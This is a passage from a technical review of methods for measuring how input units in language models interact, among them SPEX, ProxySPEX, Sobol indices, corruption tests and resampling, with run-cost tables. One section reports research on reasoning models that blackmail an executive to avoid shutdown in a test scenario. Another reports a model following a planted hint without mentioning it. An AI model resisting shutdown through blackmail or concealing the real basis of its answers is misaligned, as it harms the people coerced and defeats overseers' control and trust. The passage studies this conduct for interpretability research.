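The second step is aliasing, which fractional factorial designs try to avoid for important effects. SPEX instead lets coefficients be summed together at random, because if few are large, most sums will contain at most one large coefficient. For example, if 100 large coefficients fall at random into 256 sums, about 68% of them will be the only large one in their sum. With three draws, about 97% will be alone at least once. Subtracting the coefficients found this way from the other sums that contain them then makes it possible to find others that shared those sums.

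The third step separates coefficients that collide. In the four-run half-fraction of the bridge problem, for example, the queue report's effect was mixed with the interaction between the rule and the wind reading. Switching the rule in all four masks reverses the sign of that interaction but leaves the queue report's effect unchanged, so the estimate changes from 1 + 2 to 1 − 2.

Switching a set of units reverses the sign of every coefficient that has an odd number of its units in that set, so each coefficient has its own pattern of sign changes. Kang and colleagues choose the sets with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications, so that the pattern still identifies the coefficient when noise has flipped some of the signs. With their settings, the basic decoder is certain to work if the number of units in the interaction plus the number of wrong signs is no more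 than five. It can therefore handle three wrong signs for a pair, but none for a five-unit interaction. A refined decoder that gives less weight to doubtful signs can sometimes do better.

The surrogate is the sum of the terms found. To test it, Kang and colleagues compared its predictions with the model's outputs on 10,000 new random masks for each input. They measured fidelity with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula that always predicts the average. DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, classified the film reviews. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions from HotpotQA and DROP, a dataset whose questions require counting, sorting and arithmetic over a passage.

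| Input | Units | Additive surrogate, R² | SPEX, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The gain ranged from 4 to 49 points. SPEX wasn't always the most accurate method on shorter inputs, where a surrogate can include a term for every combination up to a chosen order. On HotpotQA questions with 16 to 31 sentences, a surrogate with every term up to third order reached 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX.

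An additive formula may fit well near the full input and still fail further away. This could explain why the additive scores on HotpotQA are low even though Liu and colleagues found a 0.97 correlation on the same dataset between the effects of deleting a paragraph and of deleting its sentences one by one. They left the rest of the text intact, while random masks remove about half the sentences and so test many more combinations. The models and the measures of agreement also differed.

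Kang and colleagues also checked some of the interactions directly. HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. In one input with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

Another test used a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. One of the strongest interactions pushing it towards the wrong answer was among four words, namely both mentions of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is a single example, but an additive score for each word could not have shown that the four acted together.

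SPEX needs tens of thousands of runs at the setting used for the table, so it doesn't help with 12 premises, where testing every mask takes only 4,096 runs.

### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs by assuming that large interactions usually contain smaller ones that also matter. Their method, published in May 2025 by much the same team, uses ordinary random masks:

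1. Run the model on random masks, keeping each unit with a probability of 1/2.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to the outputs. These are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.
4. If it improves the predictions, fit the sizes of those coefficients to the original outputs again.

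The third step is exact and requires no more model runs. Suppose a tree predicts 1 if the police notice is intact. If the notice is missing, the tree predicts 1 when the radio bulletin is intact and 0 when it isn't. At each split, half the sum of the two branches gives the terms that exclude that unit, and half the difference (missing minus intact) gives the terms that include it.

The lower split has an average of 1/2 and a coefficient of −1/2 for the bulletin. Combining this with the prediction of 1 on the other branch gives an average of 3/4 and a coefficient of −1/4 each for the notice, the bulletin and the pair. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives −1, the Möbius coefficient for a redundancy.

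Butler and colleagues tested the method on longer film reviews with DistilBERT, on HotpotQA and DROP with small Llama models, and on image-caption pairs with CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. The surrogates were about 15% to 25% more faithful on average than additive ones fitted with LASSO. This advantage grew with the number of masks, because an additive formula stops improving once it has estimated the single-unit effects well.

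On the film reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched the fidelity of SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. Fitting the trees takes time, so the whole analysis was only about three times as fast for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP, neither of which generates text. A large language model should save more time because each run takes longer, but the reduction in runs depends on whether the model's interactions have the same nested structure.

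### Whether few interactions matter

The evidence that a few interactions dominate is strongest for classifiers. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients matched the fidelity of the full set of terms on film reviews and captions. For multiple-choice questions, Qin and colleagues calculated every interaction among the words and found that the largest 3% to 5% closely reproduced language models' outputs under all masks.

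The evidence for generated answers is weaker. On DROP and on HotpotQA inputs with at least 16 sentences, SPEX left between 33% and 52% of the variance unexplained. The measured output was the probability of the original answer, so random sampling of answers cannot account for the unexplained variance. It could come from many small interactions, a few interactions among more than five units, or others that the search missed.

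Some simple patterns also require many Fourier terms. If a fact appears ten times and any one copy is enough, its effect is spread over 1,023 Fourier coefficients, each 1/1,024 the size of the effect. A single OR term would describe the same pattern, so whether a model has few interactions depends on which kind of term the tester uses to describe them.

### Whether the interactions are of low order

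Kang and colleagues set their decoder for interactions of up to five units because larger ones seldom appeared in their results. But this setting also makes larger ones hard to find, so their absence is weak evidence that they don't exist.

The surrogates that include every term up to a chosen order provide a better test. On HotpotQA inputs with 8 to 15 sentences, R² was 0.38 with single-sentence terms only. Adding pairs raised it to 0.63, groups of three to 0.77, and groups of four to 0.84. Pairs added the most, but a tester who stopped there would have missed the roughly one fifth of the total variance that the larger groups explained. Every question in the dataset needs at most three sentences, so some of the larger interactions probably involve other sentences or repeated facts.

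### Whether large interactions contain smaller ones

Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images until R² exceeded 0.9, then ranked the coefficients by size. For each interaction near the top, they removed one unit at a time and checked whether the smaller group was also near the top. On average, more than 80% of these smaller groups were.

This measure can be high even if the interactions are not nested, because every single-unit effect counts as a full success. For example, a list of 100 coefficients containing the average, 89 single units and ten pairs made up of other units would score 90%. A stricter measure counts an interaction only if it can be built up one unit at a time, with every intermediate group also on the list. Nearly 100% of the coefficients passed, so the nesting seems real for these two tasks, but 40 inputs to a sentiment classifier and an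 image matcher provide little evidence about reasoning.

An exclusive-or has no lower-order effects. Kang and colleagues give a close example in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". In an idealised version, the sentence is positive when it contains both "never" and "fails" or neither, and negative when it contains only one, so each word's effects cancel on average.

Boosted trees add one split at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the error. Splitting on "never" alone doesn't reduce the error, so nothing favors it as the first split, although a chance imbalance in the masks may lead the trees to choose it. A real classifier's scores are also unlikely to balance exactly, which would make the split reduce the error slightly. SPEX doesn't need this small reduction, because its decoder represents an exclusive-or as a single large coefficient.

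Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness in a simulation. Boosted trees performed poorly on functions built from ten interactions of five units each, with no smaller interactions. When the researchers added all the smaller ones, the trees clearly outperformed the alternatives.

### Good average fits and rare failures

R² gives every mask equal weight, so a surrogate can score well while missing an effect that shows up under few masks. Suppose two facts have equal effects, but the first appears once in the input and the second appears ten times. A surrogate that includes only the first fact has an R² of 0.996, because random masks rarely remove all ten copies of the second.

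The joint failures that Wan and Wang found in the two Qwen models were also rare, and a surrogate fitted to the average result could miss all of them. Testers looking for these failures can run the masks for which the surrogate predicts the largest changes, but this won't find a failure that the surrogate has no term for. They also need masks chosen in other ways, such as masks that remove every known copy of a fact.

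### Sensitivity to prompt wording

Interactions can change when a tester makes harmless edits to the rest of the prompt. In August 2026, Qin and colleagues measured this in 50 open models, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral, OLMo and InternLM models. They used exam-style multiple-choice questions from the ARC and MMLU collections and treated the words of each question and its options as units. They changed only the formatting around these units, such as letter case and separators, and compared the Möbius-type coefficients before and after.

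One question was which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" lowered the coefficient for "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61, but lowered the coefficient for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06. Across the questions where a formatting change altered the model's answer, about half of the large interactions reversed sign. When the answer stayed the same, most of the large interactions still reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

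High-order interactions, which involve more than two thirds of the words, were the most sensitive, and low-order interactions, which involve up to a third, were the least. Sensitivity was lower overall with larger models, instruction-tuned models, models that use all their parameters for every word, and prompts that include worked examples. These reductions came mainly from the low-order interactions, while the high-order ones remained unstable.

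Part of this pattern may come from the arithmetic of Möbius coefficients. If a formatting change shifts the log-odds under each mask by an independent amount of about 0.1, a pair's coefficient will shift by about 0.2, while a nine-word coefficient, which combines 512 outputs, will shift by about 2.3. High-order coefficients would look unstable even if the model handled complex relationships as reliably as simple ones. Measuring the same interactions with Fourier coefficients would help separate the two explanations.

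A high-order interaction found with one prompt format may disappear with another, so a tester should repeat the analysis with several formats before treating the interaction as a feature of the model's reasoning.

### Related measures for reasoning

Most of these experiments concern the words or sentences of an input. Three studies from 2026 apply related ideas to reasoning, but none fits an interaction surrogate to written steps.

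An appendix to *ICE* (2026), published in March, describes a preliminary test that deletes random groups of reasoning steps or keeps only random groups. It combines the results into a single score:

reasoning capacity = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

The score tests steps jointly, in groups containing 20% of them, but these tests seldom remove both steps of a particular redundant pair. With ten steps, each deletion removes two, and the chance that they are the two copies of the same result is only one in 45. The score also penalizes redundancy. If several steps are each enough for the answer, necessity is low and sufficiency is high, so the capacity is close to zero even if the model used those steps.

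Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (November 2026), in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping*, studied reasoning that a model does not write down by training models to pass an input through the same block of layers several times before choosing an answer. In a puzzle about the positions of objects, they let the block update only some parts of the input. For one model with 395 million parameters, updating only the story and question produced less than half of the gain in accuracy, updating only the answer options produced none, and the full gain required updating both.

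They also divided the gain using Shapley values, which assigned about two thirds to the story and most of the rest to the options. Since updating the options alone produced no gain, the options' entire share must come from interactions with other parts. The experiment used a single training run, so the exact shares may differ in other runs.

In October, Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, applied a method that separates what two sources reveal about a third quantity. For a reasoning step and the steps before it, it divides their information about the final answer into four parts:

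total information = redundant + unique to the step + unique to the earlier steps + synergistic

Information from two sources is redundant if either source alone provides it, and synergistic if both are needed. If one step calculates 3x, another calculates 2y and the answer is 3x + 2y, the two steps provide mainly synergistic information about the answer. A later step that repeats the sum adds only redundant information.

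Estimating these quantities requires many versions of the same reasoning. Halder and colleagues had another language model rewrite each problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers. They converted each step's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped these lists into ten clusters and measured how well the clusters predicted the answer. A step counts as repetitive if its redundant information sufficiently exceeds both its unique and its synergistic information.

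On PRMBench, a dataset in which annotators marked redundant steps, this rule classified 61.9% of steps correctly. A simpler method based on similar wording scored 51.6%, and another based on the information each step adds scored 48.4%.

The number of repetitive steps also correlated strongly with reasoning length for QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. Longer responses usually contain more steps that the rule can count, so we would expect some correlation even if repetition were equally common at every length.

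These measurements describe what the steps contain, not how the model uses them. Halder and colleagues did not remove any steps and rerun the model that wrote them. Two steps could contain the same information while the model relied on both, only one, or neither.

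## When combined perturbations distort the model's task

A joint test changes more of the input than a leave-one-out test, so it is more likely to change the model's task. The four outputs in the interaction formula are comparable only if the task stays the same. If one of the edited inputs is misleading, contradictory or hard to read, the formula can give a nonzero interaction even though the model doesn't combine the units when it processes the original input.

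### Broken references and contradictions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example with three sentences: John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. In the full text "he" refers to Charlie, but if the tester deletes the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John.

Suppose we extend the example by having the tester ask where the visitor to San Francisco lives. Assume that the model reads perfectly, the third sentence always stays in place, and the output is 1 if the model answers "Boston" and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 only when John's sentence is present and Charlie's is missing, so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. John's sentence has no bearing on the answer in the original text. The interaction arises because deleting Charlie's sentence changes the meaning of the third sentence, which the tester did not touch.

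In a leave-one-out test, this mistake occurs only in the run that deletes Charlie's sentence. With random masks that keep each sentence with a probability of 1/2, a quarter of all runs keep the pronoun but remove the name it refers to. Smaller units probably make the problem worse. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues masked single words instead of sentences, their additive surrogate predicted the effects less accurately. They suggest stronger dependencies between words as one possible reason.

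Corrupting a unit instead of deleting it can create a contradiction. Suppose a gauge log and a weather bulletin both give the wind speed as 75 km/h. Changing one to 45 makes the two sources disagree, while changing both to 45 keeps them consistent. The model may try to resolve the conflict in the two single-change runs, but the joint run has no conflict, so the formula mixes the effect of the wind speed with the effect of the contradiction.

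A false premise can also conflict with facts the model has learned. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) tested models on logic problems with counterfactual premises and found that the most influential steps were those that recalled facts or expressed uncertainty. When the prompt had the model first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, planning and calculation became the most influential steps, and accuracy improved.

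### The scale of the output

Some interactions appear or disappear with the scale. In this constructed example, the answer counts as kept if its log-odds are above 0.

| Premises removed | Log-odds | Probability | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0.98 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| A and B | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | −0.36 | −1 |

Removing either premise lowers the log-odds by 3, whether or not the other premise is present. The first removal lowers the probability by 25 percentage points and the second by 61, because the same change in log-odds changes a probability less when it is close to 1.

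A test that records only whether the answer changes gives the same pattern here as for the police notice and the radio bulletin, although neither premise here can substitute for the other. It also misses two large effects, since a drop of 3 in log-odds divides the odds by about 20. This can happen often in practice, as it did in most of the joint failures that Duan and colleagues analysed in their image tests.

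Measuring effects in log-odds can also create an interaction. If the probabilities are 95% with both premises, 65% with either one and 35% with neither, the effects are additive in probability but have an interaction of about 1.1 in log-odds.

Other interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps the outputs in the same order and never merges two different outputs. If deleting A has an effect only when B is missing, or its effect changes direction when B is missing, no such rescaling can make A's effects with and without B equal. Finding that single removals leave a graded output unchanged is therefore much better evidence of redundancy than finding only that the answer stayed the same.

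Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit their surrogate to log-odds because probabilities are bounded between 0 and 1, which makes them awkward for regression. Log-odds also suit evidence because, under Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. But they magnify changes near certainty. A rise from 99.9% to 99.99% increases the log-odds by 2.3, about as much as a rise from 50% to 91%, so results are worth reporting in both probabilities and log-odds.

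### Answer statements in corrupted reasoning

Many worked solutions end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24", and a model that reads the solution can copy the number. Garcia (2026) measured how much this copying affects corruption tests in *The Last Word Often Wins*. Garcia divided solutions to GSM8K school arithmetic problems into thirds, corrupted one third at a time by swapping operators and adding one to numbers, then asked the model for the answer.

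With intact solutions, Qwen 2.5-3B was right 97% of the time. Corrupting the first or middle third made almost no difference, but corrupting the last third cut accuracy to 21%, which seems to show that the model depends only on the final steps. Garcia then removed the answer statement from 300 solutions and kept all the reasoning. Corrupting the last third now lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points instead of 76. The reported p-value (0.022) is only for whether the 4-point drop differs from zero, but the difference between 76 and 4 is too large to be chance.

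A second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer statement separately, which makes it a joint test of the two. It used 300 problems per condition for Qwen 2.5-3B and 150 for Qwen3-8B.

| Reasoning | Answer statement | Qwen 2.5-3B correct | Qwen3-8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 100% | 100% |
| wrong | correct | 95% | 99% |
| correct | wrong | 40% | 35% |
| wrong | wrong | 2% | 5% |

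When the answer statement is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy by 38 points for the smaller model and 31 for the larger one. Garcia concludes that the quality of the reasoning matters far less than the answer statement, citing a loss of only 1 to 5 points when the reasoning is wrong, but this leave-one-out score was measured with the correct answer still in the text. The reasoning and the answer statement are partly redundant, with interactions of −33 and −29 points.

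Even this interaction may depend on the scale used to measure it. For Qwen 2.5-3B, the interaction would be zero in log-odds if the model's true accuracy on intact solutions were 99.8%, which is compatible with 300 correct answers out of 300. This calculation is rough because it uses accuracy over many problems instead of the log-odds for each one.

The answer statement has less influence on some larger models. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5-7B never gave the right answer in 200 attempts and Mistral-7B gave it 2% of the time, compared with 39% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 94% for Qwen 2.5-32B. All the models tested were open and had 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

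In another run, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when the answer came at the end of the reasoning, but 2% when it came in a header before the question.

When one filler sentence, in which the solver proposes to verify the computation, replaced the answer statement, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers. Corrupting the last third of the solution then raised accuracy from 6% to 16%, apparently because it damaged the filler. A more neutral sentence avoided most of these errors, but accuracy on uncorrupted solutions was only 27%, compared with 61% for the original format.

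Garcia recommends three checks for any corruption test:

- Confirm that the model does clearly better with the reasoning than with the question alone.
- Record where the text states the answer.
- Corrupt every part of the reasoning, not only the part expected to matter.

If the text states the answer, the tester should repeat the test without that statement. The same confound could explain some of the high single-step scores that Basu and Chakraborty interpreted as evidence of scaffolding or decorative reasoning.

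### Knowledge stored in the weights

A premise can be redundant with a fact the model learned in training, as in the Cold War example. Deleting every copy of the premise from the input leaves the fact in the model's weights, so a joint test can also miss the dependence.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (July 2026) varied this stored knowledge directly. They further trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then built 1,987 test items from multiple-choice questions in WMDP, an existing benchmark. Each item included three passages from the training collection and three from another collection that was not used in this training. They ranked the passages by their contribution to the answer using four methods, including the surrogate by Cohen-Wang and colleagues and the leave-one-out approximation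 by Liu and colleagues.

The rankings before and after the extra training agreed only weakly, scoring from 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The measure gives most weight to the top ranks, and two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.3. Stored knowledge may not be the only cause of the weak agreement, since further training can change a model in other ways and some of the methods use random masks. A comparison with models trained on unrelated text would help separate these explanations.

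Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to predict whether each passage came from the training collection, reasoning that a model should depend less on passages it already knows. Their best result was 52%, where random guessing would give 50%. They therefore could not tell from a low score whether the model already knew a passage or did not use it.

Their results also suggest that the passages are partly redundant. For Qwen3-32B before the extra training, the surrogate's top-ranked passage alone recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from all six. Removing that passage from the full set lost only 7% of the gain, so the other five could largely replace it.

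A model's stored knowledge can also create an interaction between two premises. Suppose one passage names a famous author, another names the author's best-known novel, and the question asks when the author was born. Neither passage gives the date, but either one is enough for the model to recall it. The model can therefore still answer if one passage is removed, but not if both are. The passages are redundant as memory cues, so the interaction reflects how the model retrieves the date rather than how it reasons from the passages.

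Asking the question without any premises can show whether the model already knows the answer. Using invented people and places is a stronger control, because the model has no stored facts about them that could replace a missing premise or contradict a stated one.

### Reasoning that the model writes again

A model can also regenerate deleted reasoning. A tester can prevent this by making the model answer immediately, but that measures how the model reads a finished text, which may differ from how it uses reasoning while writing. Garcia found that Qwen 2.5-3B was right only 2% of the time when stopped after the first step of its own reasoning, compared with 56% when it finished. The model needed the later steps to work out the answer, even though when it was given a finished solution with correct reasoning and a wrong answer, it often ignored the reasoning.

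The resampling by Bogdan and colleagues avoids this problem because the model finishes its reasoning each time. They compare the distribution of answers it reaches after the original sentence with the distribution after a different one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. They count a replacement as different if its similarity in meaning to the original is below the median for all pairs of sentences.

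In one example, a model had to work out how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. The chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

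This method requires a lot of computation. The responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With 100 continuations from each sentence, a full analysis takes about 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens if each continuation is as long as the text it replaces. Bogdan and colleagues reduced this somewhat by ignoring sentences after the model had settled on an answer. They also acknowledge that the method does not fully handle answers with several sufficient causes, or formally examine how the model corrects errors.

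Macar and colleagues address part of the problem by using only continuations in which the deleted thought never reappears. Their measure, counterfactual++ importance, jointly tests the original sentence and every later restatement. They applied it to four reasoning models in a scenario where the model can avoid shutdown by blackmailing an executive, starting from 20 responses per model that ended in blackmail.

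Under the earlier measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. Once the researchers excluded continuations that repeated the thought, sentences that set out a plan scored higher, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). The self-preservation statements were also the easiest to eliminate and disappeared after one to four attempts.

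Selecting continuations in this way can bias the score. A response that never again mentions a threatening email is unlikely to end with one, so part of the high score for plans may come from the selection. If the model nearly always repeats a thought, few continuations will qualify and the estimate will be noisy. The measure also covers everything the model wrote after the change, so it doesn't provide the outputs needed to calculate an interaction between two steps in a fixed text.

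Sentences the model wrote at the same point are less likely to seem out of place. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 11% of these sentences when they were inserted, compared with 25% to 28% of handwritten sentences and those taken from other responses. A tester who uses only the last two kinds could mistake the model's failure to engage with them for evidence that their content doesn't matter.

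The researchers also tested many steps together without leaving gaps. They gave a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and chose 40 responses in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. Then they gave the model the opening sentences of each response, without the hint, and had it finish the reasoning 100 times. The longer the opening, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Broken references can't explain this cumulative effect, because each opening was an unbroken piece of the model's own writing.

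### Comparing perturbations and using random baselines

If a result comes from the kind of edit, another kind may give a different result. *ICE*, published in March 2026, compared deletion with infill, which replaces the removed words with words from other texts. It tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four classification tasks. In each input, the researchers kept the 20% of words that an explanation method ranked as most important and removed or replaced the rest. They measured how much of the model's original preference remained:

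score retained = (score with the selected words − score with empty input) / (original score − score with empty input)

In their illustration, a film review scores 0.78 and an empty input scores 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the two words retain 79% of the preference. When unrelated words fill the gaps, the score is 0.61 and the two words retain only 39%.

Removing most of a text is likely to affect the model whichever words the tester chooses. ICE therefore compares each selection with 50 random selections of the same size and reports the share that the chosen selection beats, called the win rate. For an explanation method based on the model's attention, switching from deletion to infill moved 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task across the 55% threshold for positive evidence. The win rate changed most for Llama 3.2 on a test of whether one sentence follows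 from another, falling from 86% to 43%. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, deletion and infill both gave about 77%, which is stronger evidence that the selected words mattered.

Whether deletion or infill is the stricter test can depend on the text. Infill usually gave lower win rates on short texts but higher ones on long film reviews, where deletion leaves only disconnected fragments. Infill can also introduce words that suggest a particular answer. Even when deletion and infill give the same result, they may share a flaw, since both can remove the name a pronoun refers to.

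The choice of text unit can matter even more than the kind of edit. On 50 GSM8K problems, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model had a necessity score of 0.13 when the researchers removed words and 0.80 when they removed whole reasoning steps.

Comparison with random baselines changed many of the conclusions about reasoning steps. ICE compared its win rates with raw scores from an earlier benchmark, ERASER, which measure how much the output changes when the tester removes the selected text. On necessity, the two disagreed in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those disagreements only the raw score was positive. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the raw score was 0.95 but the win rate was 19%, so removing randomly selected text usually did at least as much damage. Some of the disagreement depends on the thresholds, which were 0.5 for the raw score and 55% for the win rate.

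Comparison with random sets can also help with interactions. If deleting any two paragraphs of a certain length produces an interaction of about −0.1, finding −0.1 for a particular pair is no evidence that the pair is special. The random sets should match the selected ones in length as well as number of units, because removing two long steps damages the text more than removing two short ones. With 50 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, which is too high if the tester is checking dozens of pairs.

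A model may have used the selected units even if removing them does no more damage than removing a random set. That will be the result if each step in the response is enough on its own to support the answer, even if the model used every step.

### Coherent rewrites and excluded combinations

Some distortions are easier to prevent than to measure. Replacing "he" with "Charlie" before the test makes all eight combinations of the three sentences meaningful. For longer texts, a language model can do the rewriting. Trinh and colleagues had GPT-4o join their six passages into a coherent document and told it to preserve every fact, add transitions and introduce nothing new.

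Rewriting each edited input separately carries more risk, because the rewriting model might restore a deleted fact, drop one that should remain, or change the wording enough to affect the answer. The tester can rewrite the intact input in the same way and check that the tested model's output stays the same, then check the edited versions for facts that were wrongly dropped or restored.

Another option is to exclude combinations that make no sense. In the John and Charlie example, this means dropping the two masks that keep the pronoun sentence but remove Charlie's. The remaining six masks cannot show whether those two sentences interact, because the formula needs an output with the pronoun sentence present and Charlie's missing. Excluding masks also makes the units dependent, which causes the same problem for Sobol indices as always keeping or removing two steps together.

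### Discounting repeated text

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, February 2026) handles repeated text differently. Its method, RISE, aims to stop a repeated statement from gaining importance just because it appears often. RISE measures how much information each unit provides about the output beyond what all the other units provide, then divides that amount by the sum of the amounts for all units.

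They illustrate this with directions to a café. One person says to turn left, a second repeats the advice, and a third says to turn right. If the traveller turns left, they argue, most of the credit should go to the first person and almost none to the second. But the formula gives both identical statements a score of zero because neither adds anything to the other, as Sengupta and colleagues themselves prove for exact duplicates.

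That proof conflicts with their claim that adding redundant text leaves the original units' scores unchanged. If a fact appears once and has a positive score, adding an exact copy reduces the original's score to zero. RISE therefore has the same weakness as leave-one-out testing when the task is to find everything that supports an answer.

In experiments, RISE gave more stable scores than standard perturbation methods when prompts contained redundant text. Stable scores aren't necessarily correct, since a method that gave every unit zero would also be stable. RISE is better suited to finding text that a prompt doesn't need, provided the tester deletes one unit at a time and recalculates the scores after each deletion. Deleting every zero-scoring unit at once could remove both copies of a fact that the model needs.

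## The cost of testing combinations

Each extra unit in a joint test doubles the number of masks. An auditor can run all 1,024 masks for ten premises, but 30 premises have more than a billion. Random baselines, coherent rewrites and repeats in several prompt formats add more runs.

### Run counts for 10, 30 and 100 units

The table counts the runs for a single input, with one run per mask.

| Method and settings | 10 units | 30 units | 100 units | What the runs buy |
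|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 31 | 101 | Each unit's effect with all the others intact |
| All pairs: the above, plus every pair removed | 56 | 466 | 5,051 | Every pairwise interaction with all the others intact |
| All triples: the above, plus every three removed | 176 | 4,526 | 166,751 | Every interaction up to third order with all the others intact |
| Every mask | 1,024 | 1.07 billion | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | Every interaction in every context |
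| Morris, 10 paths | 110 | 310 | 1,010 | A rough sign of which units interact, but not with which partners |
| Sobol, N = 512 | 6,144 | 16,384 | 52,224 | Estimates of each unit's first-order and total-effect indices |
| Sobol with pairs, N = 512 | 11,264 | 31,744 | 103,424 | The same, plus an estimated interaction index for every pair |
| SPEX, published settings | 12,800 | 18,800 | 25,500 | The largest interactions of up to about five units, if only a few are large |
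| ProxySPEX, 2 to 8 × n log₂ n | 66–266 | 294–1,178 | 1,329–5,315 | The largest interactions, if only a few are large and they contain smaller ones |

With ten units, three of these methods take more runs than testing every mask, so there is no reason to use them. In *sensobol*, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2022) call a full variance decomposition "very arduous" for ten inputs because it has 1,023 terms. That applies to inputs that can take any value in a range, but not to premises that are either present or absent.

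With 100 units, testing all pairs takes 5,051 runs and ProxySPEX at its highest setting takes 5,315, but the two methods can detect different interactions. If the outputs are free of noise, the all-pairs test is certain to find two copies of a fact when either copy is enough. It always misses a fact that appears three times, because at least one copy remains after every removal. ProxySPEX has a good chance of finding that fact, but no guarantee, because one random mask in eight removes all three copies.

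The ProxySPEX counts use the range that Butler and colleagues tested on inputs with about 60 to 512 units, so the figures for 10 and 30 units are extrapolations. They took the n log n rule from compressed sensing, a related field, and describe it as a heuristic. The SPEX counts come from an approximate formula by Kang and colleagues, 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂ n, while Butler and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for 100 units. Stopping SPEX early doesn't work well. When Butler and colleagues limited it to 8n log₂ n runs, it identified influential units better than an additive surrogate on only one of their four tasks.

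The Sobol row with pairs uses a design from the documentation of SALib, a Python package for sensitivity analysis. Besides the usual copies of table A with one column replaced from table B, the design uses copies of B with one column replaced from A. The copy of B with column i from A and the copy of A with column j from B have rows that match in units i and j and are independent in all other units, so comparing their outputs gives the variance that the two units explain together. The same 2n copies are used for every pair, so the design takes N(2n + 2) runs, whereas estimating each pair separately would take about 2.5 million runs for 100 units.

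A run also takes more compute when the model has to write more. To score a fixed answer, the model processes the input and the answer only once. If it reasons again on each run and writes 4,208 tokens per response, as in the *Thought Anchors* experiments, it would generate about 107 million tokens to apply SPEX to a single question with 100 units.

### The worst case

If a model gives the right output on every mask except one, and the tester doesn't know which, no method is guaranteed to find the exception without trying nearly every mask.

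A method that chooses each mask based on earlier results can still need all 2^n runs to find a single failing mask among n units. Until it reaches that mask, every result is the same, so it tests masks in the same order as it would for a model that never fails. If the failing mask is last in that order, the method sees the failure only on the final run. A tester who knows that exactly one mask fails can stop one run earlier and identify it by elimination. Choosing masks at random doesn't help much, because the chance of having found the failure after m different masks is m/2^n. With 30 units, a million runs give a chance of about 0.1%.

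Every saving in the table therefore depends on an assumption about the model. Suppose instead that an answer based on 100 premises fails whenever three particular premises are missing, and that nothing else affects it. Testing all triples could take more than 160,000 runs, but random masks find the cause much faster:

1. Run random masks that keep each premise with a probability of 1/2. One in eight removes all three premises, so 23 masks have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.
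2. Take a failing mask, which has about 50 premises missing, and restore them one at a time. If the answer recovers, remove that premise again. Otherwise, leave it in.
3. When every missing premise has had its turn, the ones still missing are the three that matter.

This takes about 75 runs. No method can guarantee finding the triple in fewer than 18, because each yes-or-no result can at best halve the number of remaining candidates, which starts at 161,700. In practice, other premises will usually affect the answer too, and many random masks will fail for unrelated reasons.

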